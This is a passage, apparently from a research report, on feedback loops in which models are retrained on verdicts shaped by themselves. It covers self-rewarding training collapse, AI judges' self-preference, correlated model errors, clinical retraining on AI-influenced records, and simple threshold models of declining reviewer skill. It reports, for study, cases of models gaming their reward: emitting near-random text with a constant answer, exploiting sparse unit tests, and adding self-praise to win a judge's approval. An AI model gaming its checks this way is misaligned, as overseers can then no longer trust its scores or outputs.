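| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.56 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.88 | 1.62 | 3 | 3 |
| Eventually | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3 | 3 |

The model improves in all three cases, so a developer might see nothing wrong. The developer can't rely on disagreement between the model and the verifier as a warning either, because it shrinks faster when the verifier moves more toward the model. After three rounds, the gap between them is 0.5 if the verifier doesn't move, 0.26 if b is 0.1, and zero if b is 0.5, which is the case where they end up furthest from the truth.

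The meeting point depends only on the ratio of a to b. If the developer retrains more cautiously, so that a falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while b stays at 0.1, the model and the reviewers meet at 3 instead of 1.67. Slower retraining gives the reviewers more time to pick up the model's errors before retraining removes them.

A verifier that learns from the model can also benefit from it. Suppose the model starts at 0 and the verifier at 1. A fixed verifier pulls the model to 1, but if both learn, with a equal to b, they meet at 0.5. In either case, neither rule includes the truth, so nothing pulls the pair toward it unless someone supplies it from outside.

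### When people and an AI trust each other

Real reviewers also gather their own evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) includes this in a model of one AI and N − 1 people who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new, noisy measurement. The AI pools people's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people combine with their own measurements. The AI weights each person's belief by λ₁, and people weight the AI's belief by λ₂.

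If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's belief converges to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes more and more confident in a false value.

The cause is double counting. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it learned its view from them, so they count their own evidence again as if it were new. Each trip from people to AI and back multiplies their confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When that number exceeds 1, confidence from this loop compounds, while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Chance errors in the first few measurements then outweigh everything people measure later.

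With 100 people, the threshold is a weight of only 0.1 on each side. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group, so size alone does not guarantee a false belief.

They also looked for the loop in records of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased. The drops are only suggestive evidence of the loop, because a new version may also attract different users or uses. A loss of variety also doesn't show that people came to hold false beliefs.

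### A model that marks its own work

The extreme case is a checker that adopts the model's view. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues built one for mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times, counted the most common answer as correct, and trained the model by rewarding every response that matched it.

On two of three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training on the real answer key. On the third, which had about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which maximizes a reward that measures only agreement. The researchers could have used a small set of problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

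He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall in every method they tested that rewards a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. These methods make a model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps where those answers are mostly right. This also explains why the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Very small training sets avoided the collapse.

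*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that wrong labels cause performance to collapse. It found that the majority answers became less accurate before the collapse, and that leaving out only the wrong ones kept training stable, which requires knowing which ones are wrong. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), developers have tried safeguards that need no answer key, such as taking some of the labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. These reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

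A checker can change along with the model and stay useful if it learns from something other than its own scores. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together: a Challenger that wrote hard tasks, a Solver that answered them, and a Judge that scored the answers. They retrained the Judge on pairs of answers, using how each answer was produced to assume which was better. They ranked the Solver's answer above the Challenger's because only the Solver had been trained to answer well. They also ranked an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

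This system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods got worse after two. On tasks without a single right answer, it beat them by an average of 8.0 points. The models were small (4 and 8 billion parameters), and the Judge started as a ready-made reward model, so it already had preferences from outside the loop. The method also depends on its assumed rankings being right. If breaking up a task produced longer but worse answers, the Judge would learn to score those answers higher.

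### Rewards from programs

All this matters less for some tasks, because reviewers no longer supply most of the training signal. He, Zuo and colleagues say that rewards a program can check against a known standard account for much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

The simplest such program compares a final answer with an answer key. A unit test runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof checker checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. Each typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

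The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that this happened in 57% of the groups in one experiment with a small model.

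Unlike a human reviewer, who can tire or lose skill, a test applies the same standard to the millionth answer as to the first, but someone first has to decide what to test. Unit tests cover only the inputs their writer thought of. Wen and colleagues' model exploited this gap when its reward came from just two easy tests. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended claim.

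Grading against an answer key can also mark correct work wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In two, the answer was right, but the grading program didn't recognise its wording. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole, and the key had the same quantity per gram.

If an AI writes the tests and reviewers approve them, the reviewers' declining skill can again enter the training signal, with a wider effect. An error they miss in a test can affect the grading of every answer the model gives to that problem, while an error they miss in a draft adds only one bad example.

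### AI judges with written principles

Many outputs, such as a reply to an upset customer, have no answer key. Developers can have a second model judge them by written principles or by a more detailed list of criteria, called a rubric. People usually write the principles and choose the cases used to calibrate the judge, which means adjusting it until its verdicts match known answers or trusted human judgments. People's preferences may also have shaped the judge during its training.

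Models can also do some of this work. In *EvoLM* (2026), one model writes new criteria for each question and a judge applies them. The criteria-writing model trains alongside the model whose answers it helps assess, but the judge stays fixed.

A carefully calibrated judge can stay calibrated throughout a training run. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* estimated the probability that each answer was right, and the experimenters compared these estimates with an answer key that the judge never saw. As the model in training changed, the judge's estimates stayed about twice as close to the truth as those of a standard judge, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the model's real accuracy. This result came from questions with known answers, which made it possible to check the judge.

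Calibration can also go out of date when the judge doesn't change. As users, policies or the mix of cases change, the judge can come to agree less with the human standard it is meant to apply, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. Restoring agreement takes fresh examples of that standard. If the people who supply them have come to share the model's mistakes, recalibrating would pass those mistakes to the judge.

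A model can also learn to exploit its judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an AI agent's actions. The developers warn that such a model can raise its score by adding praise for its own prediction, without predicting any better. As a safeguard, they based part of the reward on fixed rules, which give self-praise no credit.

### Do judges favour their own work?

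A judge that prefers its own writing would pull the model it trains toward its own habits. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference scores for the same answers. A judge may also pick its own wrong answer only because the question is hard, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often it does this with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from a similar model.

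Recent results conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that, for medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding authorship would do little to fix it.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges rate selections instead of written text. The judges' self-preference disappeared when they didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

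Judges may favour text that reads like their own. This would explain both results, because a bare selection has no style to favour. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier research consistent with this, including findings that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. If this explanation is right, replacing the judge with another model from the same family as the one in training would solve little.

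### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using a judge from another company helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, but so did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

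Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of questions, the model in training is wrong on 30%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the judge rewards wrong answers on 9% of all questions. It also rejects right answers on the 5% where only the judge is wrong. The model scores 74% instead of 70%, an error of only 4 points, but the reward is wrong on 14% of questions.

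Later studies find similar overlap in specialist work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of them at least one model chose the right answer.

*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult patient cases. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and none expressed doubt on any case it failed. The cases were unusual, so the figures don't describe everyday medicine. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

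*LLMs as a Jury* reports more encouraging results. Its four models, from different families, were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, and were unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions, including the two cases of faulty grading. This is consistent with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. Strong models may rarely all fail on the same question, but still agree when they do. Requiring several judges to agree can therefore remove most errors, but the judges share the errors that remain, and training would reinforce them.

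Picking judges that differ more seems to reduce shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by how poorly their texts compressed together, after adjusting for the mix of characters. On their scale for shared errors, 0 means that two models share wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the models' texts barely mattered. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate.

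### AI critics

An AI critic lists the faults it finds in an output and leaves the verdict to a person, so human judgement plays a larger part in each decision than it does with an AI judge. The reviewer has to decide whether each alleged fault is real and whether the critic missed any.

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 40% of errors and a critic misses 30%. If their misses are independent and the reviewer confirms every error the critic finds, only 12% of errors escape both. But 30% escape if the reviewer stops looking for errors the critic hasn't listed. That is still fewer than the reviewer would miss alone, but the next model trains on data that contains exactly the errors the critic missed.

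Taib and colleagues' experiment suggests that this danger is real. When mammography readers used the software, they detected fewer of the cancers it missed than they had unaided. The drop may be smaller for people reading a list of faults in a text, since that is a different task. It would matter most if the critic came from the same family as the model it criticised, because the critic would then be more likely to overlook the same errors.

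The model in training can also be the critic. *What Is Missing* (2026) turns written criticism of what an answer lacks into a training signal, and that criticism can come from a person, a stronger model or the model itself. The study compares criticism from a frozen copy of the model with criticism from the current, changing version. The researchers hypothesize that the frozen copy would give steadier feedback, even if it was the weaker critic, because a critic that changes with the model keeps changing the standard the model is trained to meet.

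### How much of the signal still comes from people?

Developers' documents confirm that people still contribute to training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists both synthetic data and human-generated text in a collection of more than 10 trillion tokens. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card, thezvi writes that the later stages of that model's training used both human and AI feedback. The contents page of Anthropic's document on the newer Claude Opus 5 lists a section on crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks.

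The evidence supports the claim that human feedback remains part of training, but it isn't enough to estimate the share, because a list of the kinds of training data doesn't give their proportions. Text written by people is also different from their judgements of a model's output, and only the judgements depend directly on reviewers' skill.

Even an exact figure for the share of verdicts that come from people could understate their influence. Suppose developers calibrate an AI judge on 1,000 human verdicts and it then scores 10 million outputs. People have supplied only about one verdict in 10,000, but if they made the same mistake, the judge may repeat it wherever a similar case comes up.

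The kind of task is probably more informative than the overall share. In mathematics and much of programming, an answer key or a good set of tests can keep the training signal accurate while reviewers lose skill, at least for the properties someone has thought to test. A program can also check that the dose in a consultation note matches the prescription, or that the refund in a reply to a complaint follows the rules. But it takes judgement to tell whether the note leaves out something important or the reply misleads the customer. An AI judge can assess this, but checking its assessment still takes a competent person or a later outcome that the model did not influence.

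## What happens when clinical AI is retrained on assisted decisions?

Hospitals sometimes have to update a clinical model after installing it, because patients, treatments and record systems change. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records, but those records include patients whose care the model has already influenced.

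That influence can distort the records in two ways. A correct warning from the AI can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, which makes similar patients look safer in the records than they were. A clinician can also accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI, which the hospital then stores as the right answer. Only the second distortion depends on how well clinicians spot the AI's errors.

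### A warning that works

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with the same pattern of test results, and 300 of them would die under ordinary care. A model correctly estimates their risk at 30% and issues a warning for any risk above 25%. The warnings lead staff to give extra treatment, which saves 100 patients, so the hospital records 200 deaths. A new model trained on those records estimates the risk at 20% and gives no warning. If staff then stop the extra treatment, 300 of the next 1,000 such patients die.

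| Version | Risk it has learned | Warning? | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 200 |

The records are accurate. A risk of 20% is correct for patients who get the extra treatment, but staff deciding whether to give it need to know the risk without it. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this problem for risk scores in general. Once a score prompts interventions, it affects the outcome, and its replacement can be miscalibrated, meaning its stated risks don't match the real ones.

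Successful treatment also makes the first model look worse than it is. It was right about the 100 patients whom treatment saved, but a test against recorded deaths counts them as false alarms. This would happen even if every clinician could spot every error the model made.

### A wrong diagnosis that becomes the record

Suppose 100 chest X-rays show fluid caused by heart failure, and a model mislabels all of them as pneumonia. Clinicians working alone would record pneumonia for 30 of these patients, but they record it for 60 when they see the model's suggestion. If the next model learns the most common label for such images, it would learn "heart failure" from the unaided records and "pneumonia" from the assisted ones.

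In a test against the assisted records, the old model would appear to be right on 60 of these 100 X-rays, although it is wrong on all of them. The clinicians copied its diagnosis into those 60 records. If they then lose skill and accept its suggestion for 80 of the X-rays, its apparent accuracy rises to 80%. Averted outcomes cause the opposite error, because they make a correct model look wrong.

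Medicine had a loop like this before AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* points out that research on diagnosed cases shapes how doctors make later diagnoses. If doctors tend to miss one form of a disease, researchers see few examples of it, and their findings can lead doctors to keep missing it. Retraining on assisted diagnoses could speed up this loop, since it doesn't require new research.

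### Simulations of wrong predictions

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model whose wrong predictions come true. The model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die, doctors replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient dies. The recorded death is accurate, unlike a copied diagnosis, but the model helped cause it. In both cases the training label changes from the right answer to the model's wrong one, so the simulation also gives a rough idea of how copied diagnoses would affect retraining.

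The data covered 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours in a Boston hospital's intensive-care units. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers set the model's false positive rate to 20%, so it wrongly flagged a fifth of survivors. They then changed the recorded outcome of some or all of those survivors to death, retrained the model, and repeated the process.

When clinicians always followed the model, its false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who dies above a random survivor, stayed about the same. The researchers reset the warning threshold after each update to keep the false positive rate at 20% on the recorded data. But that data counted patients whom the model had wrongly flagged as deaths, so the recorded rate understated the real one.

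This scenario is extreme. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 would die, and flagging 20% of the 900 survivors would produce 180 false alarms. If all 180 falsely flagged patients then died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, which a hospital would surely notice.

The researchers also simulated clinicians who followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgement. The model's false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians relied on it less. Whether the clinicians' own false positive rate was 1% or 20% made little difference. This suggests that deferring to the model does more damage than poor unaided judgement, but the simulation set the two independently. If clinicians who lose skill also defer more, the loss of skill would still matter.

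In another version, clinicians trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the decline of one type of model but not another. This version assumed that clinicians knew the model's error rate on data it hadn't influenced, which real clinicians usually don't.

Updating the model every year worked better than keeping one trained only on the first two years of data when the model had no influence on outcomes, but worse when clinicians always followed it.

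Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined what makes the damage worse. They again used intensive-care records and usually assumed that every false alarm became the recorded outcome. The threshold that initially gave the best balance between missed deaths and false alarms had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, scored slightly lower at first but produced a better model over the long run.

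A model with a 20% false positive rate, half of whose errors people corrected at random, declined less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors nobody corrected, even though about the same number of errors reached the training data at first. The 10% model had a stricter threshold, which removes only borderline errors and leaves the ones the model is most confident about, while random correction removes some of every kind. Reviewers who defer to the model mainly when it is confident may therefore do more damage than one would expect from their catch rate.

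More complex models deteriorated faster because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. In a separate test on income data, frequent updates did extra harm only if the developer discarded old data. Methods designed to find wrong labels worked poorly. On credit data, none of the three tested found the labels the model had corrupted any better than chance.

### Simulations of warnings that prevent deaths

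In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated averted outcomes using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and the same Boston hospital. They assumed that 5% to 75% of correct warnings prevented the outcome, and changed those patients' records to match. The study appeared in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2023, according to ACP Internist.

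In one scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods and retrained a model that predicts death after each one. In another, a hospital used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death, and later trained a new model to predict death from its records. The table shows each model's specificity, the share of survivors it leaves unflagged, with the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths.

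| Model predicting death | Correct warnings that prevented the outcome | Specificity without AI influence | Specificity with AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained once | 5% | 44% | 27% |
| Retrained repeatedly, average | 5% | 60% | 48% |
| Retrained repeatedly, average | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| New, after use of the kidney model | 5% | 63% | 58% |
| New, after use of the kidney model | 50% | 63% | 54% |

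After one retraining, the model wrongly flagged 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. Its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

Preventing 5% of outcomes lowers average specificity by 12 points, yet preventing ten times as many lowers it by only 7 more. This may be partly because the simulation also included neglect, assuming that 1% of the patients the model correctly judged safe died because they received less attention. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model catches 90 of them, preventing 5% of those deaths changes four or five records. With a specificity of 60%, the model correctly clears 540 survivors, and neglect changes about five of their records to deaths. So at the lowest setting, about half of the changed records may come from neglect rather than successful warnings. The comparison without AI influence apparently included no neglect, so the table probably overstates the effect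 of averted outcomes alone.

The kidney scenario shows how one model can affect the training data for another. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. Using the kidney model prevented 18 of those 404 deaths at the 5% setting and 185 at the 50% setting. A third scenario used the kidney model and a model predicting death at the same time, without retraining. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of correct warnings, accuracy fell from 45% to 33% for the kidney model and from 49% to 35% for the model predicting death.

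The labels used to retrain a diagnostic model can change when clinicians copy the AI's diagnoses into the record. Vaid and colleagues argue that diagnostic models are immune to changed labels because treatment can't alter a past diagnosis. That is true of the disease itself, but their simulations don't cover diagnoses copied from the AI.

### A system in use in Toronto

Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) uses a clinician survey and a review of records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often the system prevents deterioration. Clinicians described 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did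 next. This doesn't prove the alerts caused those actions, since clinicians may agree most readily about patients who are visibly ill and would have been treated anyway.

The researchers then simulated retraining, with effects in the range they had observed. Of the rates they modelled, a 10% chance that an alert saves the patient was closest to CHARTwatch's real performance. They estimate that retraining once would lower AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses add up, so five retrainings could lower it by up to about 10%. The loss from one retraining is much smaller than the 9.5% fall in AUC that Vaid and colleagues found with only 5% of outcomes averted. The neglect in their simulation may explain some of the gap, and the models and patients also differed.

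The Toronto study is better evidence about practice because its assumptions drew on clinicians' real responses. But nobody retrained the live system and measured the result. The study also concerns averted outcomes, so it doesn't show how often clinicians copy a wrong diagnosis or whether they do so more as they lose skill.

### How soon does the right answer arrive?

Independent ground truth can reveal a copied diagnosis if it arrives before the diagnosis enters the training data. The wait for ground truth varies widely between specialties.

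| What the AI assesses | Later check | Typical wait | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious mole or lump | Biopsy | Days to weeks | Anything nobody thought worth sampling |
| A screening mammogram judged normal | Cancer found before or at the next screening | Up to about three years in England | Cancers that are still undetected |
| A suspected bloodstream infection | Laboratory culture | Days | Some infections, especially after antibiotics |
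| Risk of death on a ward | Whether the patient dies | Hours to weeks | What would have happened without treatment |
| The wording of a scan report | Usually none | No fixed time | Poor emphasis and missing context |

Biopsies correct false alarms much sooner than missed cancers. If a radiologist follows the AI in flagging a harmless lump, a biopsy can reveal the error within weeks. But if the radiologist follows the AI in passing a cancer as normal, nobody takes a biopsy, and the error may not be discovered until the patient has symptoms or returns for screening. A developer who retrained a mammography model every three months could release 12 versions in three years, and the early versions would train on many missed cancers labelled as normal. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers missed cancers more often with the AI than without it.

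A biopsy is also not fully independent if the pathologist reads it with help from a related AI. Laboratory cultures don't have this problem, but treatment can affect them. If a correct sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics before anyone takes a blood sample, the culture may show no infection, and the warning will then look wrong in the record.

Report text is the hardest to check. Later tests may show whether a stated finding was correct, but they can't show whether the report should have emphasised something else. Much of this text can only be checked against the judgement of another clinician, who may use the same AI.

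### Remedies and their cost to patients

The most direct way to correct for averted outcomes is to withhold predictions from a random group of patients and track their outcomes. In the earlier example, 30% of them would die, which is the rate the next model needs to learn. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 320 patients. The warnings save 10 in every 100 patients, so about 32 of the 320 would die who could have lived. Withholding only 50 warnings would lead to about five such deaths, but the estimate would be accurate only to within about 13 points either way.

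Withholding warnings is hard to justify once a hospital knows that they work. It is easier to defend in an ordinary trial, before anyone knows whether they work, or during a ward-by-ward rollout, when some patients would have to wait anyway. A silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its predictions, also produces records that the model hasn't influenced. However, Adam and colleagues (2022) note that such a trial can't show how the model will affect later data.

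Copied diagnoses are easier to remedy, because the hospital only has to delay the AI's suggestion. The same study proposes asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a small random sample of patients. The difference shows how much the AI influenced them, and the developer can leave out cases where the AI's predictions seem unreliable. The main drawback is the extra time, which could matter in an emergency. If the hospital stored the initial opinions as training labels, they could serve as the fresh human labels that limit drift in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. But these opinions may not be fully independent of the AI, because Glickman and Sharot found that people can absorb an AI's bias.

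Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which predictions clinicians act on. A useful record would also show what the clinician saw and when. Without this record, a developer can't tell an averted outcome from a false alarm. Vaid and colleagues also tried marking patients whose care a prediction had changed, but retrained models relied too heavily on the marker and did worse on new patients.

Developers can also leave affected patients out of the training data. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked better than the other methods tested. But the new data then contain very few high-risk patients, the group most important for training the model. Vaid and colleagues found that dropping patients whose care a prediction had changed didn't fully restore performance.

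Colacci and colleagues removed only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and report that this may help, but it could also distort the estimated risks. In the earlier example, removing the 800 flagged survivors would leave 200 patients, all of whom died, so the pattern would always be fatal in the new data. AUC might not reveal this distortion, because it measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its risk estimates are accurate.

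Finally, developers can model the effect of treatment. If they know that the extra treatment prevents a third of deaths, they can work back from the recorded death rate of 20% to the 30% expected without it. Estimating that effect requires comparable patients who did not receive the treatment, and there are few of them if clinicians treat everyone the model flags. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinicians who treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. In one simulation, it took much longer to detect that the model had deteriorated, because the patients left to monitor were mostly those whose risk had changed least. In another, the clinicians' treatment decisions made little difference to the delay.

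### What regulators require of updates

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has also let manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release the new version, and assess the risks.

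The manufacturer's tests can detect the effect of copied diagnoses only if their reference answers are independent of the AI.

An authorised plan permits retraining, but the developer may not retrain the device, or may use data from hospitals where it isn't in use. We therefore can't tell from the number of plans how many devices are part of a closed loop. A locked model, whose parameters stay fixed during use, can learn from the decisions it influences only if its developer later trains a new version on them. It can still affect other models. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, the kidney model never changed, but its use made a new model trained on the hospital's records perform worse.

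## When does declining reviewer skill push model error past a threshold?

When reviewers lose skill, a model retrained on their work may get somewhat worse and then level off, or its errors may keep growing. The outcome depends on how reviewers respond to the model's errors. A simple feedback loop with made-up numbers shows why.

Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and c the reviewers' catch rate. Reviewers correct the errors they catch, so retraining removes a share c of the error. It also adds some new error, m, because tasks change and training is imperfect:

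new e = e − ce + m

The error stops changing when the amount reviewers remove, ce, equals the amount retraining adds, m, so it settles at m/c. If each retraining adds 4 percentage points (m = 0.04), the error settles at 5% with a catch rate of 80% and at 10% with a catch rate of 40%. Lost skill doubles the error here, but the error doesn't keep growing. Even a model that was wrong half the time would improve, because reviewers with a 40% catch rate would remove 20 points and retraining would add only 4.

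### When the catch rate depends on the model

Reviewers may stay alert by finding errors and lose concentration when errors are rare. A simple formula for this is

c = 0.8e/(e + 0.05)

The catch rate c is 40% when the error rate e is 5%, and it approaches 80% as errors become common. Setting ce equal to m gives e² − 0.05e − 0.0025 = 0, whose only positive solution is e = 8.1%. When the model gets worse, these reviewers become more alert, which brings its error rate back down.

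Reviewers may instead take the model's output as their standard, and object to less as it gets worse:

c = 0.8(1 − 2e)

Here the catch rate falls to zero when half the outputs are wrong, and stays at zero at higher error rates. Setting ce equal to m now gives 2e² − e + 0.05 = 0, which has two solutions, 5.6% and 44.4%. The higher one is a tipping threshold. If the error starts below it, the error returns to 5.6%. Above it, retraining adds more error than reviewers remove, so the error keeps growing.

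The table follows the model's error from different starting points.

| Round | Alertness depends on errors, good start | Alertness depends on errors, bad start | Standards follow the model, just below threshold | Standards follow the model, just above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 16.8% | 40.6% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 10.4% | 38.5% | 48.8% |
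| 3 | 7.7% | 8.8% | 35.5% | 51.9% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 8.2% | 25.8% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 6.5% | 79.9% |
| Eventually | 8.1% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 100% |

A threshold can exist only if the catch rate c falls by a larger proportion than the error e rises, so that reviewers remove less error in total as the model gets worse. That total also has to drop below m, the error that retraining adds each round. With c = 0.8(1 − 2e), the total starts to fall at 25% error, where reviewers remove 10 points per round. If retraining adds more than 10 points, reviewers can't keep up at any level of error, and there is no stable point. With a gentler decline, c = 0.8(1 − e/2), the total never falls, and the error always settles at 5.1%.

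### What a loss of skill does to each loop

The 0.8 in these formulas is the highest catch rate reviewers can reach, so it falls as they lose skill. The table shows the level at which the error settles.

| Highest catch rate | Catch rate never changes | Alertness depends on errors | Standards follow the model | Threshold when standards follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 44.4% |
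| 60% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 13.8% | 36.2% |
| 34% | 11.8% | 15.5% | 18.9% | 31.1% |
| 30% | 13.3% | 17.2% | None | None |

When reviewers' standards follow the model, lost skill raises the stable error level and lowers the threshold until the two meet, which happens when the highest catch rate falls to 8m, or 32% here. When the highest catch rate is 40%, error settles at almost the same level whether reviewers' alertness depends on errors or their standards follow the model. A developer therefore couldn't tell from that level whether losing more skill would be safe.

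The error could take a long time to pass the threshold. If the highest catch rate fell from 80% to 30% while the error was at 5.6%, the error would reach 22% after 20 retrainings and would then be rising by only 0.3 percentage points per retraining. It would take more than 60 retrainings to pass the 44.4% threshold. If reviewers regained their skill before then, the error would return to 5.6%, but past the threshold it would keep growing even with their skill restored (hysteresis).

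Real catch rates can be this low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. But the 32% limit depends on an invented value of m, so this result doesn't show that the physicians were near a real threshold. If each retraining added 2 points instead of 4, the limit would be 16%.

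### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage search, misses became four times as common when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and security officers are also prone to this.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Reviewers who see few errors could therefore miss a larger share of them without having lost any skill. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts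 and missing data excluded more than half of the eligible comparisons.

Lapses in attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

Rare errors lower reviewers' catch rate less than the alertness formula assumes. In the formula, reviewers catch almost nothing when errors are very rare, but Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40%. In the invented loop, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 60–70% would raise the settled error from 4.4% to about 6 or 7%.

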